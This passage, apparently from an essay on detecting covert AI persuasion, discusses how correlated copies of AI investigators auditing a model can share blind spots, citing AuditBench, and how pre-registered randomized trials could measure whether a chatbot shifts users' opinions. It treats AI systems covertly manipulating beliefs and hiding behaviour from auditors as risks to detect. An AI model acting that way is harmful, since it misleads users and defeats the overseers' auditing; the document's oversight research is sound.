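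AI investigators are cheap to run, so a developer could use thousands of them, but copies of one model don't decide independently. Suppose a given model has a 10% chance of reporting a particular campaign. If ten models decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten are copies and their shared training makes them all decide the same way, the chance is still 10%. The leak model for human conspirators also assumes independence, but the assumption fits them better because ten colleagues usually differ from one another more than ten copies do.

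In practice, copies of a model are only partly independent. They can receive different information, and what each one writes is partly random. In AuditBench, the same investigator questioning the same model sometimes found the behaviour and sometimes missed it. Running more copies makes up for chance misses, but not for a blind spot they all share. Models from different companies should make better witnesses, although they learn from much of the same text and may share some blind spots as well.

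### Experiments planned in advance

All of these substitutes examine the AI or the people around it. A planned experiment examines the people it may have influenced, so it doesn't depend on the AI's honesty or on anyone understanding its internal workings. Before releasing a new version of a chatbot, a developer could:

1. write down which opinions it will measure, and register the plan with an outside body;
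2. survey a large random sample of users who have agreed to take part;
3. give half of them the new version and make the rest wait;
4. survey everyone again after a few weeks and after several months.

Developers already do something like the third step, as OpenAI did when it trialed its April 2025 update. If OpenAI had also surveyed users' beliefs, the trial would have tested the update's influence on them, though a trial lasting months would have revealed a problem much later than the complaints did.

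Without a registered plan, a company can keep an unwelcome result to itself, as American school districts accuse Meta of doing with its study of people who gave up Facebook. Asking participants for consent would also avoid the main complaint about Facebook's mood experiment, although people who know a study is about influence may be more guarded than usual.

It's hard to know which opinions a survey should ask about. Someone testing for a slant towards one political party can ask about voting, but an unplanned influence could affect almost any opinion. If the survey covers 100 unrelated topics and uses the usual 5% significance threshold, it will produce about five false alarms even if the chatbot hasn't changed anyone's opinions.

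The researchers could instead use a threshold of 0.05% for each topic, which keeps the risk of any false alarm at about 5%. In the sample-size formula, this replaces 1.96 with about 3.48:

*n* ≈ 2 × (3.48 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 37.3 / *d*²

Detecting an effect as small as the one in Facebook's experiment (*d* = 0.02) would then take about 93,000 people in each group, compared with 39,000 for a single topic. Outside researchers could rarely run a study that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users probably could.

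A positive result would show that the new version had changed people's opinions, but not whether a person, the AI or nobody had intended the change. Investigators would have to go back to the records to find that out, though they would now know what to look for.

An AI's persuasion is harder to measure once nearly everyone uses the same system. An experiment that compares two versions of it can detect only the difference between them. Suppose the old version raises support for a policy from 50% to 55%, and the new one raises it from 50% to 56%. The experiment will find a one-point effect and miss the five points that the versions share.

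To measure the system's whole effect, researchers need to compare its users with people who don't use it at all, but those people will probably differ from users in age, work and attitudes to technology. Researchers could instead pay randomly chosen users to give it up for a month, but that study would be open to the objection Meta made to its own, that people's expectations influence their answers.

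People who never use a chatbot still have friends who do, and they read articles that AI helped to write. If a chatbot shifts its users' opinions by six points, and conversations with those users shift everyone else's by four, comparing the two groups will show a difference of only two points.

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by measuring the effect of one additional conversation. Some people in their control group presumably already used chatbots at home, so any earlier influence on their opinions was part of the baseline. To measure that influence, researchers would need to know what people thought before they began using chatbots, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to one every week.
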